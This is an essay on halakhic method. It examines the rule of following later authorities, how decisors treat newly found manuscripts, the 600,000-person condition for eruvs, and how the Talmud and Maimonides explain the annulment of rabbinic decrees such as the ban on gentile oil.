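Isaiah di Trani, who worked in Italy in the first half of the thirteenth century, used an image he credited to the philosophers to defend disagreement with earlier scholars. A giant sees farther than a dwarf, but a dwarf sitting on the giant's neck sees farther than the giant, because his height is added to the giant's. Isaiah wrote that scholars of his own time could likewise find mistakes in the work of greater men because they had learned from those men's wisdom.

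This defense of later scholars fits the decline of the generations better than any other, because it begins by granting that they are smaller. But it does not establish the rule that the later view prevails. Isaiah was defending his right to reject an opinion that he had examined and found wrong, whoever had held it. His image gives a scholar no reason to accept a late opinion that he has not examined. It also does not suggest that the latest scholar is always right, since one who has not studied his predecessors properly is like a dwarf who has not climbed up, and sees less than anyone.

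Versions of the image had circulated among Christian scholars since the twelfth century, and the idea of foreign influence can still offend. Mordechai Goodman, whose essay on the rule prompted Goldberg's objections, had to explain that he had never claimed that the sages of Israel learned their Torah from gentiles. He had cited an article on how a later scholar can allow himself to disagree with a greater predecessor.

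Medieval authorities also had to explain why the rule begins with Abaye and Rava. Colon answered that pupils had previously learned only their own teacher's system, whereas from then on they studied other systems as well. The tosafists wrote that the later sages had taken greater pains to establish the law correctly. Both explanations credit the later sages with wider study or more careful work rather than better minds, and Rava himself thought poorly of his generation's reasoning. Belief in the decline of the generations cannot by itself explain why the rule begins where it does, because it would favor the earlier scholar in every period.

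Colon's answer is a claim about how the Babylonian academies taught, and there is little evidence to check it against. The explanation fits Asher better, since he learned the German tradition as a pupil of Meir of Rothenburg and later led a community in Spain. Because he had studied more than one system, his son could treat his decisions as better informed than those of Alfasi or Maimonides.

Goodman lists three reasons for the rule. Two match Colon's and Asher's, and the third is the wisdom of the later generation. If this means that later scholars are simply wiser, it contradicts the doctrine of the decline of the generations, and few traditional authorities could have accepted it.

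Elon's explanation is more practical. He considers the rule essential because it gave the scholars of each period the authority to decide the law in light of their own circumstances and problems. This is compatible with any degree of decline, because a lesser scholar who lives among the people he rules for may still understand their situation better than a greater one who died centuries ago. But most of the disputes to which medieval scholars applied the rule did not depend on circumstances. For example, nothing changed between Maimonides' time and Asher's that could affect the number of blessings over phylacteries. Elon has identified a benefit of the rule more than the reason medieval scholars gave for it.

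How much the reasons for following later authorities have to prove also depends on whether a legal question has a single right answer. Lamm and Kirschenbaum find that some of the leading medieval Talmudists inclined to think it does. If so, the rule must help people find that answer, and Asher's argument that later authorities have fuller information gives a reason to think it will. If several answers can be valid, the rule may only have to settle which one people should follow, and it matters less who was wiser. But following the earlier scholar, or a majority of three authorities, could settle that just as well.

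### Whether the living judge counts as a later authority

Asher argues that later scholars prevail because they have read the earlier ones. By that reasoning, a competent judge in sixteenth-century Kraków has the strongest claim, since he can read Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher as well as what scholars have written about them since. Isserles does not draw this conclusion.

Historians disagree about whether medieval scholars understood the rule in this way. Israel Ta-Shma, a historian of medieval rabbinic literature, and Elon think "later" includes the scholars of one's own generation. Israel Yuval, a historian of medieval Ashkenazi Jewry, argues that the word meant a particular group of scholars from the recent past. According to Washofsky, the rule is one of binding precedent only if the later authorities are a known set of recent scholars and books, which a judge must then follow. If the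 living judge is himself a later authority, the rule lets him decide on his own reading of the sources, much as Maimonides and Asher had wanted.

Washofsky thinks Isserles clearly meant the recent books. Isserles quotes Colon when he states the rule in his gloss on Hoshen Mishpat 25:2, and Yuval had shown from Colon's many uses of the term "later authorities" that he applied it only to Ashkenazi scholars of the first half of the fourteenth century. That period runs from the editing of the tosafists' work to 1348–49, when the Black Death and the massacres that came with it struck the German communities. Washofsky adds that when Isserles criticizes Karo, he is defending great scholars of the past, and that it is hard to imagine him ranking his own contemporaries among them.

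Isserles's own lists suggest that he did not want to free the judges of his own day. In *Darkhe Moshe* he counts Alfasi, the tosafists and Nahmanides as early authorities, and the works of Mordecai ben Hillel, Asher and Jacob ben Asher as later ones. Even the most recent of these men had been dead for some two centuries when Isserles wrote.

Isserles's ruling on meat and milk supports the same conclusion. According to the Talmud (Hullin 105a), Mar Ukva waited until the next meal to eat cheese after meat. Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher understood this to require a wait as long as the time between meals, and Karo sets the wait at six hours (Yoreh De'ah 89:1). Isserles cites another view, from the tosafists and Mordecai among others, that a person may eat cheese as soon as he has cleared the table and said grace, because he has then begun a new meal. He reports that people in his region wait one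 hour, and adds that it is proper to wait six, as some do.

If only dates mattered, Isserles would have had no reason to cite the lenient view. Asher and Mordecai were both pupils of Meir of Rothenburg, and Asher outlived Mordecai by almost thirty years, so Asher was, if anything, the later authority. Isserles cites the lenient view because it came from books his communities followed and was close to their custom, so "later" here is closer in meaning to "accepted in his own communities".

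Washofsky's account may still be too narrow. Colon applied the rule to scholars who had died a century or so before him, but Isserles did not have to use the same cutoff. Isserles describes issuing a clear ruling from the standard books, only for someone to show him a responsum that overturned it. The responsa he names include Colon's own and those of Israel Isserlein, another fifteenth-century authority. The group of later authorities thus seems to have grown as communities took up newer works. A living judge would still not belong to it, though his writings might one day bind others.

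Not all the sources support Washofsky. He acknowledges that Asher's sons, Jacob and Judah, understood their father to have applied the rule to the scholars of one's own generation, although Asher never applied the word "later" to himself. Solomon Luria, Isserles's contemporary in Poland, used the word for past scholars, as Isserles did, but included more Sephardim among them.

The hardest case for Washofsky is Shalom Shakhna, Isserles's teacher, who refused to write the code his pupils wanted. According to an account printed among Isserles's responsa, Shakhna explained that people would rule by his book because the law follows the later authority. Citing Rava's maxim about the judge's eyes, he wanted judges to decide from their own reading of the sources instead.

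Shakhna seems to say that a living scholar is already a later authority, as Ta-Shma and Elon would expect. Washofsky finds it more plausible that Shakhna worried about his book's influence on future generations. On either reading, Shakhna expected the rule to make judges defer to him, and he invoked Rava's maxim against it. If he had thought the rule made every judge the latest authority in his own court, he could have written his code without concern, because nobody would have had to follow it. At most, his refusal to write it shows that a recent author might count as "later" sooner than Washofsky allows.

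Printing gave him good reason to worry. In *The Organization Of Halakhic Knowledge In Early Modern Europe*, Morsel-Eisenberg (2018) argues that between the 1470s and the 1570s Ashkenazi law changed from a flexible, personal body of learning into a more stable and uniform system. She attributes this to print, the migration of Jews from the German lands to eastern Europe, and the influence of systematic codes. A scholar could add to his own handwritten collection of rulings and rearrange it as he liked. Once thousands of readers owned the same printed code, they could easily treat it as the last word on a subject, whether or not its author wanted them to.

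Isserles wrote the kind of book his teacher had refused to write, but he shared his teacher's concern. In *Darkhe Moshe* he marks his own opinions with "it seems to me" because he feared that later readers would otherwise hesitate to question them, as if they were disputing the Torah of Moses. He wrote that anyone who wished to disagree with him could do so, and quoted Rava's maxim in support. In the preface to his glosses he writes that readers with a discerning palate should taste the dishes for themselves and not rely on others, while those who have not reached that level should keep to the established custom.

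Even if Washofsky is right that "later" meant recent books, Isserles did not think those books bound every judge. He relied on Rava to let an able scholar depart from them, and used the rule about later authorities to guide everyone else. When later Ashkenazi authorities treated a ruling against his glosses as an error in explicit law, they gave him the kind of standing he had tried to avoid.

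## Newly found manuscripts and settled law

Isserles states the rule about later authorities in a gloss (Hoshen Mishpat 25:2) that also contains an exception. He writes that if a responsum by a gaon turns up that no book mentions, and it contradicts what later authorities have settled, a judge need not follow them, because they may not have known of it and, "had they known, they would have reversed themselves". Bleich (1993), in *The Role of Manuscripts in Halakhic Decision-Making*, translates the gloss and examines how decisors have treated the medieval works that scholars have found and printed since Isserles's time.

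The exception follows from the reason for the rule. If later scholars prevail because they had studied the earlier ones, they have no advantage over a scholar whose work they never saw. Asher's test is whether a judge would have retracted, while Isserles requires only that the later authorities may have been unaware of the earlier work and might have changed their minds. But Isserles also gives the discovery less effect than Asher does, since he allows the judge to set the later authorities aside without obliging him to follow the gaon.

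Bleich notes that the same reasoning could undermine the codes. If Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher ruled without knowing of an earlier source, their ruling might not bind anyone. Its acceptance by Karo's contemporaries would not change this, because they relied on the same incomplete information.

Before the codes, scholars could welcome such discoveries. Nahmanides disagreed with earlier authorities about how to predict the start of a woman's period, when a couple must abstain from sex. He advised scrupulous couples to observe both methods. But he added that if anyone found support for one of them in the writings of the geonim, they should follow that one.

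### The public domain and the 600,000

The Torah forbids carrying things in a public domain on the Sabbath. In other streets only the rabbis forbid it, and a community can permit it by putting up an eruv, a symbolic enclosure usually made of poles with wire across the top. The Jewish Press' *How a Contentious Halachic Principle Has Shaped the Nature of Eruv* (2022) explains that, on the usual view, such an enclosure does not work in a true public domain, which needs real doors. Few towns can close their streets with doors, so almost every eruv depends on the claim that the streets inside it are not a public domain.

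The Talmud describes a public domain as an unroofed street at least sixteen cubits wide, or about twenty-five feet. Nearly all modern streets fit that description. The geonim added that the place must have 600,000 people, the number that the Torah gives for the Israelites in the desert. This law is modeled on how those Israelites carried materials for the Tabernacle. Rashi accepted the condition. Alfasi and Maimonides do not mention it, and Nahmanides could not believe that the sages of the Talmud would have left out so basic a rule. The sages also wrote that Jerusalem would have been a public domain if its gates had not closed at night, though historians estimate that about 80,000 people lived there just before the Romans destroyed it.

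Karo records both definitions (Orah Hayyim 345:7) and introduces the 600,000 condition with "some say". Isserles writes (357:3) that there is no public domain "in our day", which makes sense only if he accepted the condition.

In the early nineteenth century Jacob of Karlin challenged this in his responsa, *Mishkenot Ya'akov*. He listed newly found authorities who recognized a public domain without 600,000 people, and argued that Isserles would have ruled differently if he had seen them. He therefore forbade people to rely on an eruv even in towns that fell far short of that number. In his commentary on the tractate Eruvin, first printed in 1729, Ritva also opposed the 600,000-person condition and claimed that most authorities rejected it. According to Eruv Online (2022), a blog that campaigns for eruvs, his claim made several decisors reluctant to rely on the condition.

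Ephraim Zalman Margolioth replied in his responsa, *Bet Efrayim*, that nobody can tell what most of the early authorities thought, and that the Jews had accepted the rulings of Karo and Isserles as binding. According to Eruv Online's *Part 6* (2020), he also treated the condition as an established custom of France and Germany. He then counted the authorities anyway and found a majority for the condition. Jacob replied at length, but Bleich finds that he never addressed the argument that a count is impossible.

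The appeal to the code is weak because Karo recorded both opinions and his commentators disagree about which he preferred. Margolioth was really defending Isserles, who had allowed judges to depart from authorities who had not seen an earlier source. But Isserles's exception does not fully fit Jacob's evidence. It concerns a lost responsum by a gaon, and the geonim known to have discussed the 600,000 condition supported it. Jacob's new sources were mostly medieval commentators, so the exception helps him only if "gaon" means any great early authority, as it sometimes did.

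Yehiel Michel Epstein, who wrote the code *Arukh ha-Shulhan* later in the century, accepted Jacob's sources and agreed that the old reason for permitting eruvs was wrong, but he did not want to forbid them. He permitted them instead on the ground that a city has a public domain only if it has a single main thoroughfare on which all the other streets depend. Tradition's *Unpacking the Iggerot* recounts that Moses Feinstein rejected this leniency.

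Israel Meir Kagan adopted Jacob's count in his *Mishnah Berurah*, the most widely used modern commentary on this part of the *Shulhan Arukh*. He advised God-fearing people to be strict but did not think others who carried should be stopped. Eruv Online's *Part 13* (2020) points out that Kagan did not own *Bet Efrayim* and so had seen only one side's list. With works since published from manuscript, the blog now counts more than seventy early authorities for the condition and thirteen against, though its preliminary list names only forty and eleven. It also moves Rabbenu Tam and Rashbam, whom Jacob had counted as strict, to the other side.

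The tally comes from a blog that advocates a cause, so it may be biased. Many of the authorities on the longer list also came from Rashi's own school, so they are hardly independent. But if the tally is even roughly right, manuscripts helped Jacob in his own day and Margolioth afterwards, which supports Margolioth's objection that nobody can know when the count is complete.

### Eibeschutz on lost books and the accepted code

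Margolioth took his objection from Jonathan Eibeschutz, an eighteenth-century rabbi and commentator on the civil part of the *Shulhan Arukh*. In a money case, a defendant who holds the disputed property can plead that he relies on a minority opinion, and the court will leave the property with him. Eibeschutz asked whether the defendant could rely on an opinion in a newly printed manuscript. He saw that unknown writings also make it hard to tell which opinion the majority held. Maimonides' opinions are well known because he wrote a famous code, but most of his contemporaries may have disagreed with him in books that persecution kept from publication or that never circulated widely.

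Eibeschutz answered that the missing opinions no longer mattered. He had received a tradition that the scholars of Karo's generation accepted the *Shulhan Arukh* as binding. He also had "no doubt" that Karo and Isserles wrote with divine inspiration. Later scholars had raised many objections to their rulings and found penetrating answers, and he did not believe that two such busy men could have planned all this themselves. A defendant therefore could not rely on an opinion that neither Karo nor Isserles mentioned.

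The tradition about acceptance is hard to believe as history. Chaim Joseph David Azulai, a younger contemporary of Eibeschutz, passed on a similar report that almost two hundred rabbis had approved Karo's method of deciding by majority. Bleich observes that this would not explain the authority of Isserles, who attacked the method. Solomon Luria rejected the *Shulhan Arukh* altogether, partly because he thought some of its rulings came from corrupt texts. The code became standard through use, over the objections of some of the best scholars of its time. That use is a good reason not to unsettle people's practice whenever a library publishes a manuscript, but it does not make a ruling correct if Karo misunderstood his source.

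If Isserles wrote his glosses with divine help, as the argument from inspiration holds, he also had that help when he wrote that later authorities lose their advantage if they missed an earlier source. Bleich supposes that Eibeschutz would have called this gloss irrelevant to rulings in the code. But Isserles makes no exception for the code's rulings, and he told discerning readers to judge his work for themselves.

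The Hazon Ish defended the code without relying on a majority. In a letter included in his commentary, he argued that a majority binds only when a court takes a formal vote. Scholars who count opinions, he wrote, do so because they cannot decide for themselves, whereas a man of Karo's stature could deliberately choose a minority view. A longer list of dissenters would therefore not show that Karo was wrong. This argument protects the code well, but it does not fit Karo's own account, in which he followed majorities to save time.

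### The Hazon Ish on unchecked copies

He also objected to the manuscripts themselves. He once wanted to draw a legal conclusion from a comment by Rabbenu Hananel, an eleventh-century North African commentator whose work the publishers of the Vilna Talmud had printed from a manuscript, but he added that he did not know whether anyone could rely on such a text. Even careful scribes make mistakes. Scholars had studied and corrected the familiar books for generations, but nobody had done this for a work that lay forgotten in a library. He was most doubtful about conclusions that depend on an author's exact wording.

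Binyamin Richler, an expert on Hebrew manuscripts whom Bleich quotes, notes that a scribe who copied a book of 100,000 words with 99.5 percent accuracy would leave 500 mistakes in it, and that few scribes were that accurate.

Yet continuous use could damage a text. Stampfer (2023), in a study of a responsum by Saadia Gaon, describes how copyists and editors took apart and reassembled collections of geonic responsa, often shortening or dividing the answers to suit their needs. In many cases the version that reached later readers is not the original. Cambridge University Library gives the example of a scribe who did not know Judeo-Arabic and began to copy a responsum, realized that he was writing gibberish, and left a blank space. The original turned up in the Cairo Genizah, a synagogue's store of discarded writings. A forgotten manuscript may also have been copied less often than a popular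 book and so contain fewer errors.

The Hazon Ish had given a reason to distrust manuscripts and check them for errors, but Feinstein used a similar suspicion to reject texts because he disagreed with them. Feinstein believed that non-Jews receive no heavenly reward for keeping commandments that do not bind them. When a correspondent showed him that two earlier authorities had written the opposite, he replied that the passages must be the work of incompetent students, and that he was not responsible for what appeared in newly published manuscripts. Bleich finds this reply tenuous, since several other sources, including a responsum by Maimonides, also contradict Feinstein.

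Writers in the journal *Tradition* debated how strictly the Hazon Ish applied his own objection. Zvi Yehuda, a former student of his, opened the debate in 1980. Israel Hayom's *Personal letters by rabbi known as Hazon Ish come to National Library* (2021) reports that Yehuda received letters from him in the 1940s. According to *Archeology Part 2* (2018), Yehuda quoted him as saying that even Moses's Torah scroll would be invalid if it did not agree with the tradition.

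Shnayer Leiman replied in 1981 that the Hazon Ish did not completely reject new discoveries. The Hazon Ish had written, in Leiman's translation, that one should not "overly" rely on them, and he sometimes used them himself. In one case he followed Luria against later authorities because they had not had Luria's book, the same reasoning as in Isserles's gloss. Leiman also thought the Hazon Ish would have welcomed a correction to the Talmud's text if it was necessary, persuasive and supported by parallel passages.

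Bleich had access to letters published in 1990, which neither Yehuda nor Leiman could have used. In one, the Hazon Ish writes that providence decided which readings of the Talmud would survive, and Bleich concludes that Yehuda was probably right about corrections to the Talmud. Bleich explains the use of Luria by noting that Luria's books circulated only after the *Shulhan Arukh*, so relying on them did not disturb it. But Leiman's main point stands. The Hazon Ish's written rulings are better evidence of his practice than a remark a student remembered, and they show him using new texts with caution.

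### Ettlinger and a misread gaon

Jacob Ettlinger, a leading German rabbi of the nineteenth century, rejected a ruling in the *Shulhan Arukh* because he believed it rested on a misunderstanding. Jewish law forbids a husband to lie on his wife's bed while she is menstruating, and a bride counts as a possible menstruant after the marriage is consummated. Hai Gaon, who headed a Babylonian academy in the early eleventh century, wrote that her bed does not become impure, because her status is only doubtful. This puzzled Abraham ben David, since Jews no longer kept the laws about objects becoming impure. He concluded that Hai meant the husband may lie on the bed. Asher and then Karo adopted this view (Yoreh De'ah 193:1).

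A collection of geonic responsa published in Leipzig in 1858 contained an explanation that Abraham had apparently not known. It described a custom by which everyone, not only the husband, avoided a menstruating woman's bed so that people would not forget the old laws of purity. Ettlinger concluded that Hai had exempted the bride only from this custom. The restriction on her husband was a matter of law and still applied when her status was in doubt, so Ettlinger forbade what Karo had permitted.

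Bleich distinguishes Ettlinger's case from finding a new opinion. Ettlinger had evidence that Karo's own source meant something other than Karo thought, so he could overrule Karo while still believing that Karo was entitled to reject other scholars' views. A newly found opinion shows only that someone disagreed, and Karo may have known that already.

The distinction is sound, but a misreading does not always invalidate the ruling. Ovadia Yosef, a leading Sephardic decisor of the twentieth century, pointed out that Abraham had recommended the lenient rule on grounds of reason while admitting that he had no earlier support for it. The rule was therefore Abraham's own opinion, and Asher and Karo could follow it even if he was wrong about Hai. Bleich thinks this may be why Ettlinger's ruling did not win wide acceptance.

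Apparent proof of a misreading can also turn out to be wrong. Karo considers a woman who expects her period on a certain date but does not know whether the last one began before or after sunrise. He requires the couple to abstain only during the day, relying on Asher's report of Abraham ben David's view. But in the printed edition of Abraham's book, Abraham required them to abstain for the full twenty-four hours. Moses Sofer, a leading Hungarian rabbi of the early nineteenth century, concluded that Asher and Karo had used a corrupt copy, and partly for this reason he ruled for the longer period. New editions of the book later included notes by Abraham's rival, Zerahiah ha-Levi, who reported that Abraham had first required the full day and night and then changed his mind. Shmuel Wosner, a twentieth-century Israeli decisor, therefore returned to Karo's ruling.

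The dispute over the public domain is harder to classify. Jacob of Karlin found new opinions, which should count for little under Bleich's distinction. But if Isserles accepted the 600,000 requirement because he thought most authorities did, a correct count of them would undermine his ruling as much as a misquotation would. If he accepted it because his communities already lived by it, the count would make no difference. Isserles does not say which reason he had. It is therefore more useful to ask, as Asher does, whether the judge would have retracted than to classify the document. A misread source is usually better evidence that he would have retracted than another scholar's disagreement.

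Bleich suggests a further reason to take Jacob's sources seriously. Karo had recorded the stricter definition of a public domain, so it was already a legitimate opinion. New support might therefore strengthen it in a way that such support could not strengthen an opinion Karo never mentioned.

### Whether a discovery can make the law more lenient

Jacob and Ettlinger both used new sources to forbid something, as did Shneur Zalman of Liadi, the founder of Chabad Hasidism, in a ruling about leavened food. Jews may not own leavened food during Passover and often sell it to a non-Jew beforehand. The buyer usually makes a down payment and owes the rest, but Shneur Zalman required him to pay in full or provide a guarantor. He explained that many medieval works had not yet been printed when the main commentators on the *Shulhan Arukh* wrote, so people should not rely on those commentators' leniencies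 in so serious a matter. His brother identified the source as a responsum by Alfasi, which lets a seller cancel the sale if he demands the balance and does not get it. Moshe Sternbuch, a modern decisor, defends the usual practice by arguing that manuscripts do not change the code's rulings.

Bleich warns that Ettlinger and Shneur Zalman might not have accepted a leniency on the same kind of evidence. Isserles gives some support for treating leniencies differently from stringencies. His gloss on Hoshen Mishpat 25, in Sefaria's text, allows judges to depart from the codes but adds that a judge should not be lenient where widely accepted works are strict, unless he has a tradition from his teachers.

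This is a reasonable way to handle risk, since someone who is too strict suffers inconvenience while someone who is too lenient may sin, but it does not strengthen the evidence for a strict ruling. A copyist's mistake could have produced an unnecessary prohibition just as easily as a mistaken permission. If judges corrected only the mistaken permissions, new discoveries could never make the law more lenient.

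The preference for strictness cannot settle a lawsuit, because whatever one party gains the other loses. Shimon Shkop, a Lithuanian Talmudist who died in 1939, discussed a man who accepts a stranger as his brother and gives him part of his own inheritance. The stranger later dies childless, leaving only property he acquired after receiving that share. Isserles divides this property equally among all the brothers, relying on a report of the view of Meir ha-Levi of Toledo, a thirteenth-century authority. Shkop found that Meir's own book, by then in print, gave the first claim to the brother who had shared his inheritance, unless the other brothers had lost theirs. Shkop wrote that he was afraid to contradict Isserles, but that when the mistake was so plain "it is a mitsvah to declare that Rema's ruling is not correct" (Rema is the usual Hebrew name for Isserles).

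## The ban on gentile oil and how a rabbinic decree is annulled

In the third century, the court of a patriarch named Judah, who led the Jews under Roman rule, permitted Jews to eat the olive oil of gentiles, which earlier sages had banned. Because the ban was a decree, a later court needed the power to repeal it and could not undo it by showing that the sages had misunderstood the Torah.

The Mishnah (Avodah Zarah 2:6) lists gentile foods that Jews may not eat but may otherwise profit from, including oil, bread, and milk that a gentile drew with no Jew watching. It adds that "Rabbi and his court" permitted the oil. "Rabbi" normally means Judah ha-Nasi, but the Talmud credits the decision to his grandson, Judah Nesi'ah, so Rashi removed the remark, according to the Steinsaltz Center's *Avodah Zarah Daf 35b*. *Kosher Olive Oil in Antiquity Reconsidered* (Rosenblum 2009) cites the historian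 Martin Goodman's suggestion that both men issued the ruling, as Roman emperors sometimes reissued laws that people were not obeying.

### How the Talmud explains the repeal

The Talmud's discussion, which Sefaria's *Shemen Akum* prints in full, begins with a dispute between Rav and his colleague Shmuel over where the ban came from. Rav held that the biblical Daniel had decreed it. Shmuel held that the oil was forbidden because gentile jars had absorbed forbidden food and passed the taste on. He argued that his explanation made the repeal easy to understand, because a forbidden taste does not make a food forbidden if it spoils the food, and Judah's court could have decided that the jars only made the oil worse. The repeal would be harder to explain if Daniel had issued a decree, since under the Mishnah (Eduyot 1:5) no court may set aside another's decision unless it is greater in both wisdom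 and number.

Rav first attacked the report of the repeal because it came from Rabbi Simlai of Lod, and the people of Lod, he said, made light of decrees. Shmuel offered to send for Simlai, which embarrassed Rav. Rav then cited Daniel's refusal to defile himself with the king's food and the wine the king drank (Daniel 1:8). He read the word for drinking as a plural that covered oil as well as wine. Shmuel thought Daniel had bound only himself. In the Jerusalem Talmud's version, as given in Dafyomi.co.il's *Who Prohibited Their Oil?*, Shmuel presses Rav until Rav eats the oil.

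The Babylonian Talmud then cites another statement by Rav, which lists the ban on the oil among eighteen decrees that the students of Shammai and Hillel passed on a single day. (Brand's *The Eighteen Decrees* summarizes a tradition in the Jerusalem Talmud that Shammai's students stood by with swords and spears that day and killed some of Hillel's students.) To reconcile Rav's two statements, the Talmud supposes that Daniel banned the oil in the city and the students extended the ban to the field.

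Judah's court therefore faced two obstacles. It had to be greater than the court that passed the eighteen decrees, and Rabbi Yohanan had taught that not even the prophet Elijah and his court could repeal them.

Rav Mesharshiya answers that the eighteen decrees are permanent because they spread among most of the people, but the ban on oil did not. Rabbi Yohanan himself reported that "our masters" had investigated the oil and found that the ban had not spread. They relied on two earlier sages who said that a court issues a decree only if most of the public can live by it. A later amora based this rule on a verse in Malachi that curses "this whole nation", inferring that the curse for breaking an ordinance applies only if the whole nation has accepted it.

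On this explanation, Judah's court could overrule the earlier court by establishing a fact about how people behaved, even if it was not the greater court.

### Whether the ban had really failed to spread

Evidence from outside the Talmud makes the finding less certain. Josephus, the first-century Jewish historian, writes that King Seleucus Nicator (ruled 312–281 BCE) gave money to Jews who would not use foreign oil so they could buy their own. He also accuses his rival John of Gischala of profiteering from the ban. By one of his accounts, eighty pints of oil cost four drachms in John's town in Galilee, while the Jews of Caesarea Philippi paid a drachm for two pints, ten times the price. Josephus says he let John sell there because he feared the crowd would stone him if he refused.

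John could charge such prices only if many Jews kept the ban. Rosenblum thinks the story about Seleucus concerns only some Jews, but he accepts that by Josephus's time Jews considered gentile oil forbidden. Perhaps the ban was strong in Syria and weak elsewhere, or perhaps people had stopped keeping it by the third century.

The second possibility raises the question of whether a later court must find that a decree never spread, as Rashi thought, or only that most people do not keep it now. Karo discusses this in his commentary on Maimonides but leaves it open. If present neglect is enough, the public can escape a decree by ignoring it until some court investigates.

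Historians have also asked why Judah lifted the ban. Goodman thinks Judah did so because he could find no legal basis for it. Rosenblum objects that the sages kept other bans they could not justify. In the Mishnah just before the one about oil, Rabbi Joshua fails to explain why gentile cheese is forbidden and finally changes the subject, but nobody lifts the ban on cheese.

Rosenblum prefers an economic explanation. Oil was a staple, it was harder to make at home than bread, and it did not raise the fear of idolatry that wine did. He gives another case of a sage responding to prices. When the price of a pair of sacrificial birds rose to a gold denar, Rabban Simeon ben Gamaliel reduced the number of offerings that some women had to bring, and the price fell the same day. The economic explanation fits the Talmud's account well, since people who could not afford permitted oil would have been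 unable to keep the ban.

Judah Nesi'ah did not want to go further. Fuchsberg Center's *Avodah Zarah, Daf Lammed Zayin, Part 1* translates a story from the next page of the Talmud in which he tells his attendant Simlai about the oil, and Simlai wishes he would permit gentile bread too. Judah answers that people would then call his court "the permitting court". Maimonides later advised any court that has permitted two things not to rush to permit a third.

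The tosafists concluded from this story that Judah could have permitted bread if he had not feared for his court's reputation, so the ban on bread must not have spread either. They used this argument to defend Jews of their own day who ate gentile bread (Hebrew text, Steinsaltz Center page). They added that, according to the Jerusalem Talmud, a court had permitted it. But some Babylonian Jews took the ban seriously, since the Talmud reports that Rava, or perhaps another sage, told students not to speak to a man named Aivu because he ate gentile bread. Without the Jerusalem Talmud's statement, the tosafists could only have guessed what Judah's court would have found if it had looked.

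### Maimonides's rules for repealing decrees

Maimonides turned these discussions into rules (Laws of Rebels 2:2–7, on Sefaria). Before a court issues a decree, it must consider whether most of the public can keep it. Whether a later court can annul the decree depends on how widely people adopted it and why the sages made it.

| The decree | Who may undo it |
|---|---|
| It spread among all Israel and was not a safeguard around Torah law | A court greater than the first in wisdom and in number, even if the reason has lapsed |
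| It spread among all Israel and was a safeguard | No later court |
| Most of the public never took it up | It is void, and the court may not force people to keep it |
| The sages thought it had spread, but a later court finds that it has not | The later court, even if it is lesser |

The oil belongs in the last row.

The separate rule for safeguards solves a problem in the Talmud's answer. Rav Mesharshiya says that nobody can repeal the eighteen decrees because they spread, and Abraham ben David concluded from this that even Elijah cannot repeal any decree that the people have accepted. But Abraham also held that a lesser court may annul a decree once its reason has lapsed. If no court can repeal an accepted decree while its reason lasts, and a lesser court can annul it afterwards, it is hard to find a case in which a court's greatness matters.

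Maimonides treats the eighteen decrees as an exception, which leaves other decrees that a greater court can annul. His commentators explain that the eighteen were permanent because they were safeguards. The Soncino translation of the *Babylonian Talmud* supports this on the same page, where it quotes Rav as saying that the decrees were meant to guard against idolatry. The sages banned gentile bread and oil because of gentile wine, the wine because of intermarriage, and intermarriage because of idolatry.

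In practice, this exception could leave even a greater court little to repeal. According to a medieval text in Sefaria's *Rabbinic Goldilocks*, every court should investigate at length before it relaxes an old ban, in case an earlier court knew the thing was permitted and forbade it as a safeguard. If nobody recorded why a ban was made, a cautious court would leave it in place. Moses Sofer later narrowed the exception by allowing a greater court to repeal a safeguard whose reason no longer applied.

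It is also unclear how to tell whether one court was greater than another. In his commentary on the Mishnah, Maimonides compares the two courts' wisdom by the reputation of their heads, and their number by how many sages accepted each court's decision. In the lecture *Topics in Halakhic Thought*, Michael Abraham says this count would include Rabbi Akiva, who he says did not sit on the Sanhedrin because his family were converts. Abraham ben David took "number" to mean the judges' age.

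On Maimonides's reading, the rule is a test of support, and a repeal prevails only if more scholars accept it than accepted the decree. But nobody recorded how many scholars had accepted the ancient decrees, so a later court could not make the comparison. Michael Abraham points out that if every generation were lesser than the one before, no later court could pass the test of wisdom, and the rule could never be used to annul a decree. He infers that a later court can sometimes be greater.

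### The fruit that adorned the markets of Jerusalem

In Maimonides's scheme, a decree stays in force even after the reason for it no longer applies. This rule comes from a discussion in the Talmud (Beitzah 5a–b) of the fruit of a vineyard's fourth year, which the owner had to eat in Jerusalem. An owner who lived far away could exchange the fruit for money and spend it on food there. But the sages decreed that anyone within a day's walk must bring the fruit itself, "to adorn the markets of Jerusalem with fruit" (Sefaria's translation).

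After the Temple fell, Rabbi Eliezer, who had a fourth-year vineyard near Lod, wanted to give up its fruit to the poor. His students told him this was unnecessary because his colleagues had already voted to let owners exchange the fruit for money. They meant Yohanan ben Zakkai, who led the rabbis at Yavneh after the destruction.

The Talmud infers that without the vote the decree would still have bound Rabbi Eliezer, even though its purpose was gone. Rav Yosef, a Babylonian amora, states the general rule that whatever a court established by vote requires another vote to permit it. He cites a precedent from Sinai, where God told the men to stay away from their wives for three days before he gave the Torah, and still had Moses tell them to return to their tents when the time was over.

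Rav Yosef applied the rule to a question about an egg. While the Temple stood, witnesses to the new moon once came so late in the day that the Levites sang the wrong song at the afternoon offering. The court therefore stopped accepting witnesses after the time of that offering. If they came later, people kept both that day and the next as the New Year. The two days counted as one long holy day, so people could not eat an egg on the second day if it was laid on the first. When Yohanan ben Zakkai allowed witnesses all day again, Rabbah concluded that the egg was permitted. Rav Yosef disagreed because the court had voted again on the witnesses but not on the egg.

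Abaye objected that no court had ever voted to forbid the egg. The ban had followed from the rule about witnesses, he argued, and should have ended with it. His objection limits Rav Yosef's principle to what a court voted on, without rejecting it.

Two other sages kept the ban on the egg, according to Sefaria, because the Temple might soon be rebuilt and the old rule restored. Anybody can eat an egg without asking a scholar, so people would go on eating it because they had done so the year before. The sages did not have the same worry about the witnesses, since only the court handles testimony and it would know why the rule had changed.

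Abraham ben David objected to Maimonides that Yohanan ben Zakkai had annulled the decree about the fruit because its reason had lapsed. Abraham assumed that Yohanan was not greater than the sages who had made the decree.

The Talmud's wording favors Abraham ben David, because Rav Yosef asks for another vote and neither he nor Rabbi Eliezer's students mention a greater court. But the passage doesn't support Abraham ben David's assumption that Yohanan was lesser. Michael Abraham traces that assumption to the belief in the decline of the generations, which Maimonides need not have shared. Maimonides could suppose that Yohanan was wiser than the earlier judges, but it is harder to suppose that Yohanan had more sages behind him just after a war that had ruined Jerusalem.

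The Mishnah gives another version of the repeal (Ma'aser Sheni 5:2, in the translation on *Mishnayos Maaser Sheni Perek 5 Mishnah 2*). When produce increased, the sages let people exchange the fruit even if the vineyard was close to the city wall, on condition that they could restore the old arrangement whenever they wished. Rabbi Yose dates the condition to after the Temple's destruction and says the old arrangement was to return when the Temple was rebuilt.

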